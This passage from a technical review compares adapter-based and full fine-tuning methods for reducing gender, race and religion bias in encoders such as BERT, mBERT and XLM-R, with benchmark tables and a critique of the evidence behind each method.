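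| BERT Large | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.52 | 65.95 |
| Zari, swapped text | 64.31 | 62.68 |
| Zari, more dropout | 52.87 | 59.13 |
| Full fine-tuning on swapped text | 57.60 | 60.55 |
| ADELE | 58.12 | 62.18 |

At equal size, ADELE did better on CrowS-Pairs than retraining from scratch and about as well on StereoSet. This supports the 2021 claim better than the original comparison did. Full fine-tuning did slightly better than ADELE on both tests, but gaps this small reflect only a few sentence pairs, and the study gives only one score per model. The dropout model came closest to neutral, but in the original experiments by Webster and colleagues, this much dropout lowered BERT Large's F1 score on working out who a pronoun refers to from 0.93 to 0.88, while the model trained on swapped text scored 0.92.

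### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Even at equal size, the Zari models differ from ADELE in their training text and schedule as well as in the number of weights updated. Xie and Lukasiewicz ran a more controlled test in 2023. They trained BERT Base and GPT-2 on the same random 20% of a gender-swapped Wikipedia corpus, for two passes. For each model, they updated all the weights in one version and trained only adapters with a bottleneck size of 16 in another. They picked the learning rate separately for each method and repeated every run with five random seeds. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

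| Model and training | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unmodified | 57.25 | 60.28 | 5.17 | 84.17 |
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 56.11 ± 2.15 | 56.43 ± 0.72 | 5.52 ± 0.08 | 84.22 ± 0.19 |
| BERT, adapters | 51.68 ± 0.52 | 56.04 ± 0.43 | 4.93 ± 0.04 | 84.97 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-2, unmodified | 56.87 | 62.65 | 29.67 | 91.01 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 55.88 ± 1.27 | 61.88 ± 0.55 | 81.78 ± 0.66 | 90.24 ± 0.14 |
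| GPT-2, adapters | 52.29 ± 1.13 | 60.33 ± 0.46 | 35.26 ± 0.35 | 90.87 ± 0.11 |

On CrowS-Pairs, adapters moved BERT's score most of the way to neutral, while the reduction from full fine-tuning was not statistically significant. Full fine-tuning results also varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.15 against an average reduction of 1.14, so a single run could have shown a clear improvement or none. On StereoSet, which has 1,026 gender items compared with 262 in CrowS-Pairs, the two methods performed almost equally. Adapters therefore appear to have reduced gender bias in BERT at least as well as full fine-tuning.

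Full fine-tuning did the clearest damage to GPT-2, raising its perplexity from about 30 to 82. Much of this increase came from the training text. GPT-2 had learned from web pages, but each training example in this experiment was a single sentence from Wikipedia. When Xie and Lukasiewicz instead used long passages from a public copy of GPT-2's web corpus, full fine-tuning raised perplexity only to 38.

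However, adapters lost their main advantage on the long passages. In single runs, GPT-2 with adapters scored 51.15 on CrowS-Pairs after training on single sentences, 59.92 after long Wikipedia passages and 56.87 after the web text. The unmodified model also scored 56.87. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that a swapped word has less influence when the loss is averaged over a long example. Their strong results with adapters may therefore depend on short training examples as well as on the frozen weights.

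They also compared the methods by training the original BERT on WinoBias, where the task is to work out who "he" refers to in sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". On the harder sentences, full fine-tuning reached an average F1 score of 69.5 and adapters 66.3. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 2.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.5 with adapters. This was a single run, but it suggests that adapters give up some accuracy and treat the two kinds of sentence more evenly.

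The result for BERT does not extend to every encoder. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also trained ADELE's adapters on BERT Base and RoBERTa Base. In BERT Base, adapters and full fine-tuning again performed alike, lowering the weighted CrowS-Pairs score from 60.85 to 53.26 and 54.34 respectively, while both slightly raised the StereoSet score. In RoBERTa, full fine-tuning lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 70.01 to 49.97 and the StereoSet score from 66.50 to 52.96. ADELE left the CrowS-Pairs score almost unchanged at 69.44 and raised the StereoSet score to 70.02. The gap of 17 to 19 points between the methods is too large to come from a few sentence pairs, but its cause is unclear. Because XLM-R takes its design from RoBERTa, findings for mBERT may not hold for it. Liang and colleagues have since compared adapters with full fine-tuning in both mBERT and XLM-R.

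Adapter debiasing was still a common baseline in 2026. *DebiasRAG* (2026), which reduces bias with retrieved text instead of training, includes it in its comparisons. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also include it in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. In their table, ADELE moves BERT from 58.01 to 54.20 on CrowS-Pairs and from 60.28 to 46.27 on StereoSet, which would be an overcorrection. They credit this baseline to Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, whose own StereoSet scores for ADELE on BERT Base are above 62 with or without the weighting. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 46.27 score is weak evidence that ADELE overcorrects.

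### Factual knowledge

With adapters, BERT had lower perplexity on WikiText-2 than before, meaning that it predicted the text better. This improvement may only reflect additional training on Wikipedia, the source of both WikiText-2 and the debiasing text, so it may not support the claim that adapters preserve a model's knowledge.

Xie and Lukasiewicz tested factual knowledge more directly with LAMA, four collections of fill-in-the-blank statements. Precision at 10 is the percentage of statements for which the correct word is among the model's top ten predictions:

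| Collection | BERT, unmodified | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 28.69 | 21.43 | 21.97 |
| T-REx | 56.87 | 53.72 | 51.65 |
| ConceptNet | 38.77 | 37.59 | 36.47 |
| SQuAD | 44.59 | 47.21 | 44.26 |

BERT did worse with adapters than after full fine-tuning on three of the four collections, including T-REx, where precision was 51.65 with adapters and 53.72 after full fine-tuning. On Google-RE, BERT lost about a quarter of its correct answers with either method. These figures come from a single run, so they don't prove that full fine-tuning retains more knowledge, but they provide no evidence that freezing the weights protected BERT's factual knowledge. Xie and Lukasiewicz conclude that adapters "largely maintain" this knowledge, which is a fair description of most of the results, but it is fully preserved only once the adapters are removed.

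The training text probably caused much of the loss on Google-RE, which tests a model's knowledge of where and when people were born and where they died. Every method in the study lost between 5.5 and 7.3 points on it, even prompt tuning, which trains only 12,288 numbers in a few vectors placed in front of the input. The training text was a gender-swapped encyclopedia with many false sentences about real people, which could explain why such different methods lost similar amounts.

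The results for GPT-2 were more favourable to adapters. GPT-2's precision at 10 rose slightly on all four collections with adapters, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 2.5 points on ConceptNet. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the gains to the facts in Wikipedia, some of which GPT-2 may have learned during debiasing.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always damage a model as much as it did in the RoBERTa experiment by Fatemi and colleagues. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a different objective, which rewards the model for making the same predictions when only a demographic word in the prompt changes. BERT's GLUE average fell from 79.24 to 79.09. How much a model forgets evidently depends on the text, the objective and the length of training, as well as on how many weights change.

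One way to limit side effects is to use the adapter less often. *Acmite* (2026) describes a debiasing adapter that switches on only when the input is similar enough to known stereotypes, on the grounds that applying it everywhere can alter unrelated behaviour. All other inputs go through the frozen model alone, so their outputs do not change.

### Race and religion

Lauscher and colleagues proposed separate adapters for other kinds of bias, such as race and religion, but tested only gender. When Xie and Lukasiewicz tried race and religion, a bottleneck size of 16 was no longer enough, so for BERT they used 192 for race and 384 for religion. The religion adapters have about 7.1 million weights in total, or 6.5% of BERT's size.

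| BERT | Race, CrowS-Pairs | Race, StereoSet | Religion, CrowS-Pairs | Religion, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.33 | 57.03 | 62.86 | 59.70 |
| Full fine-tuning | 57.65 ± 3.61 | 57.67 ± 0.70 | 65.33 ± 2.73 | 60.76 ± 1.38 |
| Adapters | 57.20 ± 4.16 | 59.10 ± 0.45 | 68.00 ± 4.33 | 58.93 ± 1.19 |
| SelfDebias | 56.70 | 54.30 | 56.19 | 57.26 |

Adapters significantly reduced only one of the four scores and made two worse. Full fine-tuning had much the same problem, which suggests that the cause is the swapped text rather than the adapters. The word lists contain only six sets of terms each for race and religion. Some terms are ambiguous, so a program may turn "black paint" into "asian paint". Other swaps produce false statements, as when the program replaces "america" with "china" in a passage about geography.

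SelfDebias, which did better on all four scores, involves no swapping or training. It adds a description of the bias to the input, checks which words this makes more likely, and lowers their probability in the model's normal output. For gender, it damaged BERT's predictions, raising perplexity to 7.07, compared with 4.93 with adapters. For race and religion, it did less damage and reduced bias more, so CDA adapters were not the best choice for either.

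### What "sustainable" rests on

The title of the ADELE paper calls the method "sustainable", and Lauscher and colleagues contrast it with the large carbon footprint of earlier methods. They support this with the number of weights that ADELE trains, about 885,000, rather than with measurements of time or energy. The training run was still long, at about 13 million updates, which would take 15 days at ten updates per second. Retraining the Zari model from scratch took one million updates, but with larger batches. It followed the recipe by Devlin and colleagues, which uses 256 sequences per update, or 256 million in all, compared with about 211 million sentences in ADELE's two passes through its corpus. ADELE still needed far less computation, because a sentence is much shorter than most of those sequences, which can have up to 512 tokens.

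Later experiments suggest that such a long run is unnecessary. The times that Webster and colleagues and Xie and Lukasiewicz measured were:

| Training | Model | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zari, from scratch | BERT Large | 36 hours | 8 × 16 TPUs |
| Zari, more dropout | BERT Large | 3.5 hours | 8 × 16 TPUs |
| Full fine-tuning | BERT Base | about 6 hours | one TITAN RTX graphics card |
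| Adapters and similar methods | BERT Base | 4–5 hours | one TITAN RTX graphics card |

The largest saving by far comes from starting with a pretrained model, which full fine-tuning also does. Across three methods that train few weights, including adapters, freezing the original weights saved only another one to two hours out of six and reduced memory use from about 19 gigabytes to between 12 and 17. The time saving agrees with the estimate that freezing leaves about two thirds of the computation.

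CDA does not always require retraining from scratch. The six-hour run by Xie and Lukasiewicz used CDA to update every weight in an existing model. Comparisons that assume retraining from scratch can exaggerate the difference, as when Lan and colleagues list CDA's training time as "very long" beside half an hour for their own method.

Some debiasing methods need no training. One of them, SentenceDebias, finds a gender direction in a model's sentence vectors and subtracts it. It brought BERT's CrowS-Pairs score to 52.29, close to the 51.68 reached with adapters, but did worse on StereoSet, scoring 59.37 compared with 56.04 for adapters. For a model as small as BERT, adapters' consistent results and small files are therefore stronger reasons to choose them over full fine-tuning than the computation they save.

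The memory that adapters save matters more as models grow. In full fine-tuning, the gradients and Adam's running averages take up about 1.3 gigabytes for BERT Base but about 96 for a model with 8 billion weights, not counting the model itself. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) debiased a model of that size, Llama3-8B, with LoRA, which, like an adapter, trains a small addition to a frozen model. Its overall StereoSet score fell from 67.69 to 51.71, while its language score fell by only 0.4 points. The training examples came from another part of StereoSet, which made the test easier, but the gender score on CrowS-Pairs also moved from 60.31 to 49.62.

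## Keeping, switching and combining debiasing modules

Developers usually train an encoder for a task after debiasing it. In 2021, Lauscher and colleagues found that this later training could undo most of ADELE's effect on BERT. They called this loss "fairness forgetting" and proposed preventing it by freezing the debiasing adapter and training a second adapter for the task. Later methods let a developer combine several debiasing modules, adjust their strength, or switch them on only for certain inputs.

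### Fairness forgetting

Webster and colleagues reported in 2020 that debiasing survived training on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task. But STS-B has only 5,749 training examples, compared with 392,702 for MNLI, which trains a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on samples of 10,000 to 200,000 MNLI examples, with and without the debiasing adapters. They updated all the weights, including those in the adapters, and ran each experiment five times. They measured bias on Bias-NLI, which contains sentence pairs about gender and occupation for which the correct answer is "neutral". Their metric, net neutral, is the average probability that the model assigns to that answer.

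After training on 10,000 examples, the debiased model still scored much better than ordinary BERT. By 25,000, most of the advantage had gone, although the debiased model stayed slightly ahead with larger training sets. Scores for both models varied widely between runs, so the experiment shows only roughly how much training removes the effect.

The loss is unsurprising because MNLI training rewards correct labels and contains no term for gender bias. When every weight can change, training may overwrite the adapters' corrections or change the surrounding layers so that the corrections no longer work.

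### The task-adapter remedy

Lauscher and colleagues kept the debiasing adapter out of the later training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the debiasing adapter on gender-swapped text, as before.
2. Freeze it, along with BERT's original weights.
3. Add a task adapter on top of the debiasing adapter.
4. Train only the task adapter on MNLI, plus the output layer that any classifier needs.

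If $\Theta$ stands for the original weights, $\Phi$ for the debiasing adapter and $\Psi$ for the new weights, full fine-tuning adjusts all three to reduce the task loss, while the remedy solves

$$\Psi^* = \arg\min_{\Psi} L_{\text{task}}(\Theta, \Phi, \Psi).$$

With this procedure, the model labelled 55.7% of Bias-NLI pairs neutral, compared with 12.7% when Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned the debiased model in full. Net neutral rose from 0.173 to 0.504. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.13% to 81.30%, a drop they considered tolerable.

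They concluded that the remedy retained most of ADELE's debiasing effect. However, their comparison has a gap, which is easiest to see when the neutral shares are set out by training method:

| | All weights trained | Only a task adapter trained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.010 | no result |
| BERT with debiasing adapter | 0.127 | 0.557 |

The comparison lacks a result for a task adapter on undebiased BERT. If that model also labelled about half the pairs neutral, the improvement would come from training fewer weights and have little to do with ADELE. This is plausible because Bias-NLI gives a higher score to any model that answers "neutral" more often, whatever the reason.

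Freezing the debiasing adapter keeps its weights unchanged, but the task adapter that comes after it can still learn to cancel its corrections if that helps with the task.

### Later evidence on the missing control

No later experiment fills the gap exactly, but several come close. *MABEL* (2022), which introduces a debiasing method based on sentence-inference data, reports a Bias-NLI test in which only a linear output layer was trained on top of a frozen encoder. Undebiased BERT's accuracy started high but fell noticeably as training went on. A frozen encoder can therefore score well on Bias-NLI without debiasing, at least early in training. The later fall suggests that freezing alone may not keep the score high.

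In Xie and Lukasiewicz's WinoBias experiment, a task adapter on undebiased BERT also left a smaller gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences than full fine-tuning did. GPT-2 showed no such benefit, with gaps of 0.7 points for the adapter and −0.1 for full fine-tuning. These were single runs, but the BERT result shows why a task adapter needs its own baseline.

Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) come closest to the missing comparison in *MAFIA*, though they tested sentence similarity instead of inference. They trained debiasing adapters much as in ADELE, then froze them and trained a task adapter on top. Their word list for gender has only 68 pairs, compared with ADELE's 193, but it also covers non-binary identities. Their undebiased baseline appears to be plain BERT with the same kind of task adapter. The average difference between ratings for different gender identities was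 0.09 with the gender adapter, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

That would be good evidence for the debiasing adapter if the model had kept its accuracy, but its correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.78 to 0.66. When Jain and colleagues looked at the ratings, they found that the debiased model gave similar scores to almost every pair. These are some of their examples, in paraphrase, on a scale from 0 to 5:

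| Sentence pair | BERT | With gender-debiasing adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A plane took off from New York for Los Angeles / a plane is travelling between them | 4.09 | 3.50 |
| A male pilot in flight / a train crash in a valley | 1.25 | 3.16 |
| A female pilot in flight / a train crash in a valley | 1.79 | 3.19 |

The difference between the man and the woman shrank from 0.54 to 0.03, but the model now rated a flight and a train crash as fairly similar. So part of the reduction from 0.18 to 0.09 probably came from the model becoming less useful.

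ADELE may do less damage. Jain and colleagues also trained an adapter with ADELE's original word pairs, and its language score on StereoSet was 82.91, close to plain BERT's 84.17. The adapter trained on their own list scored 70.36. They report no similarity results labelled ADELE, so the effect of placing its frozen adapter beneath a task adapter is still uncertain.

### Rebalancing associations and removing gender information

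ADELE's adapter rebalances associations. It should make "doctor" about as likely after "she" as after "he", but the model can still distinguish the two pronouns. Other modules are meant to remove gender information, so that a classifier can't predict a person's gender from the model's vectors.

Rebalancing and removal require different training and different tests. Rebalancing needs a list of word pairs, and researchers check it with stereotype tests. Removal usually needs texts labelled with the gender of their author or subject. To check it, researchers freeze the finished model and train a new classifier, called a probe or an attacker, to predict gender from the model's vectors. With two genders, a balanced accuracy of 50% means the probe does no better than chance.

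Debiasing an encoder for fair outcomes doesn't necessarily remove gender information from it. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024) describes an experiment with task adapters on plain BERT and on a version that earlier researchers had debiased for fairer outcomes. On BIOS, the dataset of biographies and occupations by De-Arteaga and colleagues, probes could still recover gender to a great extent. On PAN16, a set of tweets, they recovered more gender information from the debiased version than from the plain one. The original debiasing was aimed at fair outcomes, so these results don't mean it failed, but a developer who wants gender information removed can't rely on an encoder debiased for another purpose.

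Removal can also take away gender information that a task needs. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* that a search engine should ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but may need it for "earliest pregnancy symptoms". In a language such as Spanish, a model also needs to know a person's gender to choose the right adjective endings. This is a reason to prefer rebalancing for a general-purpose multilingual encoder, and to save removal for tasks where gender should play no part.

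### DAM: one adapter per attribute

Kumar and colleagues' method, DAM (Debiasing with Adapter Modules), gives each protected attribute, such as gender or age, its own adapter. Their main objection to ADELE's remedy is that it stacks its adapters. The task adapter learns to work with the output of the debiasing adapter below it, so a developer can't simply remove the debiasing adapter. DAM places the adapters side by side, and each receives the same vector $u$ from the Transformer layer.

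An AdapterFusion layer then combines their outputs. It uses attention to compare $u$ with the task adapter's output $v_t$ and the debiasing adapters' outputs $v_{b_1}, \dots, v_{b_k}$, and returns a weighted average:

$$o = a_t v_t + \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_{b_i}, \qquad a_t + \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i = 1.$$

The weights $a$ depend on the input, so the mixture can differ from one token to the next.

Training has three stages, and the encoder stays frozen throughout. First, the task adapter learns the task. Next, each debiasing adapter trains against a classifier that tries to predict its attribute from the model's final vector. The classifier's weights change to improve the prediction, while a reversed gradient changes the adapter's weights to make it worse. Finally, Kumar and colleagues freeze all the adapters and train the fusion layer on

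$$L_{\text{fusion}} = L_t + \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_{b_i},$$

where $L_t$ is the task loss and the $L_{b_i}$ are the attribute losses, again with reversed gradients. To turn debiasing off, a developer uses the task adapter's output and skips the fusion layer. This restores the original task model exactly.

The results for BERT Base show that DAM removed much of the gender information at almost no cost in accuracy:

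| Model | BIOS: task accuracy | BIOS: gender probe | PAN16: task accuracy | PAN16: gender probe | PAN16: age probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 84.84 | 67.80 | 92.34 | 70.00 | 42.93 |
| One adapter for task and debiasing | 84.40 | 60.94 | 89.91 | 52.92 | 21.79 |
| DAM | 84.86 | 58.93 | 92.44 | 51.58 | 21.95 |

The PAN16 task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The dataset has five age groups, so chance level for age is 20%. DAM came close to chance for both age and gender on PAN16, but not for gender on BIOS, where schools, hobbies or other details in the biographies may reveal gender even after names and pronouns are removed.

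Freezing most of the weights may reduce some stereotype scores, but it did not remove gender information here. Full fine-tuning without debiasing gave gender probe scores of 67.15 on BIOS and 71.10 on PAN16, nearly the same as a task adapter alone.

Separate adapters had a clear advantage when Kumar and colleagues debiased BERT-Mini, a much smaller model, for gender and age together. DAM reduced the gender and age probe scores to 53.28 and 21.91, compared with 56.99 and 26.72 for a single adapter trained on everything. In BERT Base, as the table shows, a single adapter removed about as much information as DAM but reduced accuracy more, and its accuracy varied by nearly two points between runs. The adapters aren't fully independent, since debiasing BERT Base for age alone also lowered the gender probe score from 70.00 to 59.18.

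DAM has many more trainable weights than ADELE, with 24.8 million for BERT Base, or 23% as many as full fine-tuning. Developers must also train a new fusion layer for each task. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an attribute from a model does not ensure that it works equally well for each group.

### ConGater: adjustable strength

A DAM user can turn debiasing on or off but has no setting in between. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, introduced ConGater, whose strength a user can set after training. While an ADELE adapter adds a correction to a token's vector, ConGater multiplies each number in the vector by a value between 0 and 1:

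$$\text{output} = h \odot g, \qquad g = \text{t-sigmoid}_{\omega}(v), \qquad v = W_2 \tanh(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $h$ is the output of the Transformer layer, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are trained weights. The gate function is

$$\text{t-sigmoid}_{\omega}(x) = 1 - \frac{\log_2(\omega + 1)}{1 + e^{x}}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1.$$

The user chooses $\omega$. At $\omega = 0$, the fraction is zero, so every gate value is 1 and the vector passes through unchanged. At $\omega = 1$, the function is the ordinary sigmoid. For $x = -2$, the gate lets through 100% of a number at $\omega = 0$, 48% at $\omega = 0.5$ and 12% at $\omega = 1$. For $x = 2$, it lets through 100%, 93% and 88%. The gate can therefore suppress the parts of a vector that carry gender information and leave most of the rest.

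Training uses only the two extreme values of $\omega$. With $\omega = 0$, the model learns the task. With $\omega = 1$ and the task weights frozen, the gate learns from both the task loss and a debiasing loss. Intermediate values work without separate training. In BERT Base, probes detected steadily less gender information as $\omega$ increased.

At full strength, ConGater lowered the gender probe's score on BIOS to 58.7, compared with 67.0 for an ordinary task adapter. Its task accuracy was 85.0%, against 84.3% for the adapter. The gate may have contributed little to this gain in accuracy, because Masoudian and colleagues trained all of the Transformer layers on the task before freezing them, but trained only the adapter in their adapter baselines. For the same reason, setting $\omega$ to 0 restores the task-trained model rather than the original encoder.

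They measured the trade-off between search quality and neutrality using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 215 queries for which gender could bias the results. Search quality is the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting only the top ten. Neutrality measures how free those ten results are from an imbalance of gendered words, with 1 as the ideal score.

| Model | Search quality | Neutrality |
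|---|---|---|
| ConGater, $\omega = 0$ | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, $\omega = 0.4$ | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, $\omega = 0.8$ | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, $\omega = 1$ | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Full fine-tuning, strongest debiasing | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| Ordinary adapter, strongest debiasing | 0.023 | 0.965 |

At a neutrality of about 0.97, ConGater's search quality was twice that of full fine-tuning and seven times that of an ordinary adapter. Its trade-off between neutrality and quality gets steeper as $\omega$ approaches 1, although Masoudian and colleagues describe it as linear. Raising $\omega$ from 0 to 0.8 increased neutrality by 0.039 and reduced quality by 0.026. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 increased neutrality by only 0.028 and reduced quality by 0.040. A user who can accept slightly less neutral results can avoid most of the loss in quality by stopping at 0.8.

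ConGater handles two attributes at once by multiplying their gates. The two controls are not fully independent, since on PAN16 changing the strength for age also changed how much gender information remained. One of the best settings used a strength of 1 for age and only 0.1 for gender.

Masoudian and colleagues also tested whether removing gender information made outcomes fairer. Like De-Arteaga and colleagues, they compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men in each occupation. The average gap on BIOS shrank only slightly. They conclude that removing gender information and achieving fairer outcomes are not necessarily correlated, and they warn against using the adjustable gate to allow biased decisions in areas such as job recommendations.

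### Combining adapters for several biases

Jain and colleagues used AdapterFusion to combine four debiasing adapters (for gender, race, religion and profession) and put a task adapter on top. Unlike DAM's adapters, these debiasing adapters rebalance associations. The fusion layer is trained on the task loss alone.

Combining the adapters restored much of the accuracy lost when each was used alone. The correlation with human similarity ratings rose to 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the gender adapter alone and 0.45 or 0.46 for each of the others. The gender difference was 0.12, between the gender adapter's 0.09 and plain BERT's 0.18. In the example of the flight and the train crash, the fused model's ratings were 1.35 for the man and 1.45 for the woman. The fusion result is the better evidence that debiasing adapters can reduce bias under a task adapter, because accuracy also improved. However,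 the fusion layer adds trainable weights, which may explain some of that improvement.

Developers should test each combination of adapters, because an adapter that reduces one bias can increase another. The race adapter reduced the differences for race and gender but raised the difference for religion from 0.07 to 0.19.

*Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined five adapters in a question-answering model. It used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some of the benchmark's passages don't contain the answer, and the correct choice is then an option such as "unknown". For example, if a passage says only that a man and a woman applied for an engineering job, a model should not guess which of them is better at maths.

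Each adapter trained on 500 questions about one kind of bias: age, gender, disability, religion or socioeconomic status. A fusion layer then trained on all 2,500. For questions without an answer in the passage, the loss was

$$L = L_{CE} + 0.1 \cdot D_{KL}\left(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p\right),$$

where $L_{CE}$ rewards the answer "unknown", $p$ is the model's distribution over the remaining options and $\mathcal{U}$ gives them all equal probability. The second term penalises a model that leans towards one group even when it correctly answers "unknown".

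DeBERTa-V3-Large, an English encoder, answered all the gender questions correctly for both kinds of passage, compared with 67% and 91% for BMBI, an earlier debiasing method. Its accuracy was also at least 91% for every kind of bias without its own adapter, such as nationality and race. Because all of these questions have the same format, the model may have learned when to answer "unknown" more than it unlearned particular stereotypes. On CrowS-Pairs, which has a different format, the results for RoBERTa were less consistent. Its gender score moved from 59.54 to 45.80, closer to the neutral value of 50, but its race score fell too far, from 69.18 to 39.53.

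To test transfer to another language, Rani and colleagues also trained the adapters in XLM-R on English questions and tested the model on a Korean version of BBQ, without any Korean training. For gender, accuracy rose from 31% to 100% when the passage didn't contain the answer and from 69% to 82% when it did. The second increase matters because a model that always answered "unknown" would get the first kind of question right and the second kind wrong. For religion, accuracy rose from 44% to 62% when the passage didn't contain the answer and stayed at 81% when it did.

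Some of the Korean improvement may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, because the baseline was pretrained XLM-R with no such training. In English experiments on another benchmark's questions about race, general question-answering training raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 12% to 88%, and debiasing added only four more points. The same training raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 1% to 31%, and debiasing then raised it to 94%. Testing XLM-R in Korean with this training but no debiasing would show whether it resembles DeBERTa or RoBERTa.

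### Acmite: debiasing only some inputs

*Acmite*, from October 2026, describes a module that decides for each input whether debiasing is needed. It uses LoRA, and its training encourages the model to give the same response whether or not a stereotype appears in its context.

The switch relies on a collection of 3,953 short descriptions of gender stereotypes. A separate text encoder, $e$, turns the input $x$ and each description $B_i$ into vectors. The module computes the highest similarity,

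$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_i \cos\left(e(x), e(B_i)\right),$$

and switches on if $s_{\max}(x) \ge 0.60$.

In Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, the switch prevented a substantial loss of ability:

| Phi-4-mini | Science questions (ARC) | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Everyday physics (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.26 | 80.89 | 77.15 |
| Module always on | 57.51 | 77.71 | 69.21 |
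| Module switched by similarity | 61.60 | 81.20 | 76.93 |

The module switched on for only 0.96% of the science and maths inputs and 9.25% of the physics ones. The scores with the module always on are further evidence that frozen weights don't guarantee unchanged behaviour.

Bias fell moderately. Phi-4-mini's gender score moved from 59.06 to 55.63 on CrowS-Pairs and from 67.45 to 64.39 on StereoSet, where 50 is neutral. Llama-3.1-8B improved by similar amounts, from 63.44 to 59.38 on CrowS-Pairs and from 70.68 to 68.06 on StereoSet. Qwen3-4B improved less.

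Two results are hard to explain. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 switched the module on for 97% of CrowS-Pairs inputs, yet debiasing became weaker, with a score of 58.13. The switch may treat the two sentences of a pair separately. At a threshold of 0.60, the module might then process the stereotyped sentence and the original model the other, so the test would be comparing scores from two different models. Llama's maths score also fell from 84.15 to 80.94. The switch depends only on the input and uses the same threshold for every model, so if it turned the module on for fewer than 1% of the maths inputs, the score should not have fallen by three points.

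### Which modules have been tried on multilingual encoders

Most of this evidence comes from English. Lauscher and colleagues tested the task-adapter remedy on English BERT, not mBERT. DAM's experiments used two sizes of English BERT, and ConGater's used English BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. *Acmite* covers text-generating models and uses only English bias tests. None of these experiments test whether a multilingual encoder keeps its debiasing in one language after task training in another.

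Open-DeBias tested XLM-R in Korean. Jain and colleagues applied their fused adapters to both mBERT and XLM-R, using English debiasing text, and tested them on translated similarity tasks in French, Italian, Hindi, Tamil, Marathi, Swahili and Gujarati. The fused adapters improved XLM-R in all seven languages and mBERT in all but Swahili, where it became significantly worse.

Those results use a combined score that Jain and colleagues call useful fairness:

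$$\Psi = \rho \cdot (1 - \Delta),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with human similarity ratings and $\Delta$ is the average difference in ratings between groups. For the multilingual comparison, they averaged the score over gender, race and religion. It can rise because a model has become more accurate, or because it treats religions more evenly, with no change in gender bias. In English BERT, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and most of that increase came from better accuracy.

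## An English-trained adapter tested in other languages

Lauscher and colleagues tested whether debiasing in English carries over to other languages by moving ADELE from English BERT to mBERT. They trained the adapters only on gender-swapped English text, then measured bias in German, Spanish, Italian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish, so any improvement is zero-shot transfer. In 2020, Sheng Liang and colleagues had already used English to debias mBERT in Chinese with a method called DensRay, as Reusens and colleagues note.

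In the ADELE paper, the transfer results are fairly encouraging for German but much less clear for the other five languages, although the abstract describes the transfer to all six as successful.

### German

German is the only one of the six languages in which Lauscher and colleagues measured bias in whole sentences. They used both versions of BEC-Pro, which tests how much a profession changes the probability of a gendered word:

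| BEC-Pro | English, mBERT | English, with ADELE | German, mBERT | German, with ADELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 0.81 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Pairs below 0.1 | 8% | 23% | 8% | 11% |
| Pairs below 0.7 | 55% | 93% | 39% | 62% |

The relative reductions in average bias are

$$\frac{0.81 - 0.30}{0.81} = 63\% \text{ in English}, \qquad \frac{1.10 - 0.67}{1.10} = 39\% \text{ in German}.$$

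In German, revealing the profession typically changed the odds of a male word against a female one by a factor of 3.0 before debiasing and 2.0 afterwards. In English, the factor fell from 2.2 to 1.3.

How much of the effect carried over to German depends on the measure. Bias fell by 39% in German and 63% in English, so the relative reduction in German was 62% of that in English. The absolute reduction was 84% of the English one (0.43 / 0.51) because German bias was higher to begin with. The share of pairs below 0.7 rose by 23 percentage points in German and 38 in English, which again gives about 60%. But the share below 0.1 rose by only 3 points in German, compared with 15 in English. Out of 2,700 pairs, that is about 80 more nearly neutral pairs in German and 400 more in English. The adapter weakened many strong German associations but brought few of them close to neutral. One would expect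 a partial effect like this if mBERT's representation of gender is partly shared across languages and partly specific to each.

Lauscher and colleagues write that ADELE is as effective in English on mBERT as on English BERT, which is roughly right. After debiasing, mBERT had slightly less bias than English BERT (0.30 compared with 0.39), but it also started with less, and its relative reduction was smaller (63% compared with 71%).

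The German result is harder to interpret because German BEC-Pro mostly reflects the gendered endings of job titles. The averages that Bartl and colleagues report for a German BERT give a similar bias for professions with mostly women (−0.71), balanced professions (−0.78) and professions with mostly men (−0.68). If mBERT behaves similarly, much of its starting score of 1.10 is unrelated to stereotypes. It may behave somewhat differently, because the German BERT is a single-language model that keeps capital letters, while the mBERT version in ADELE ignores them.

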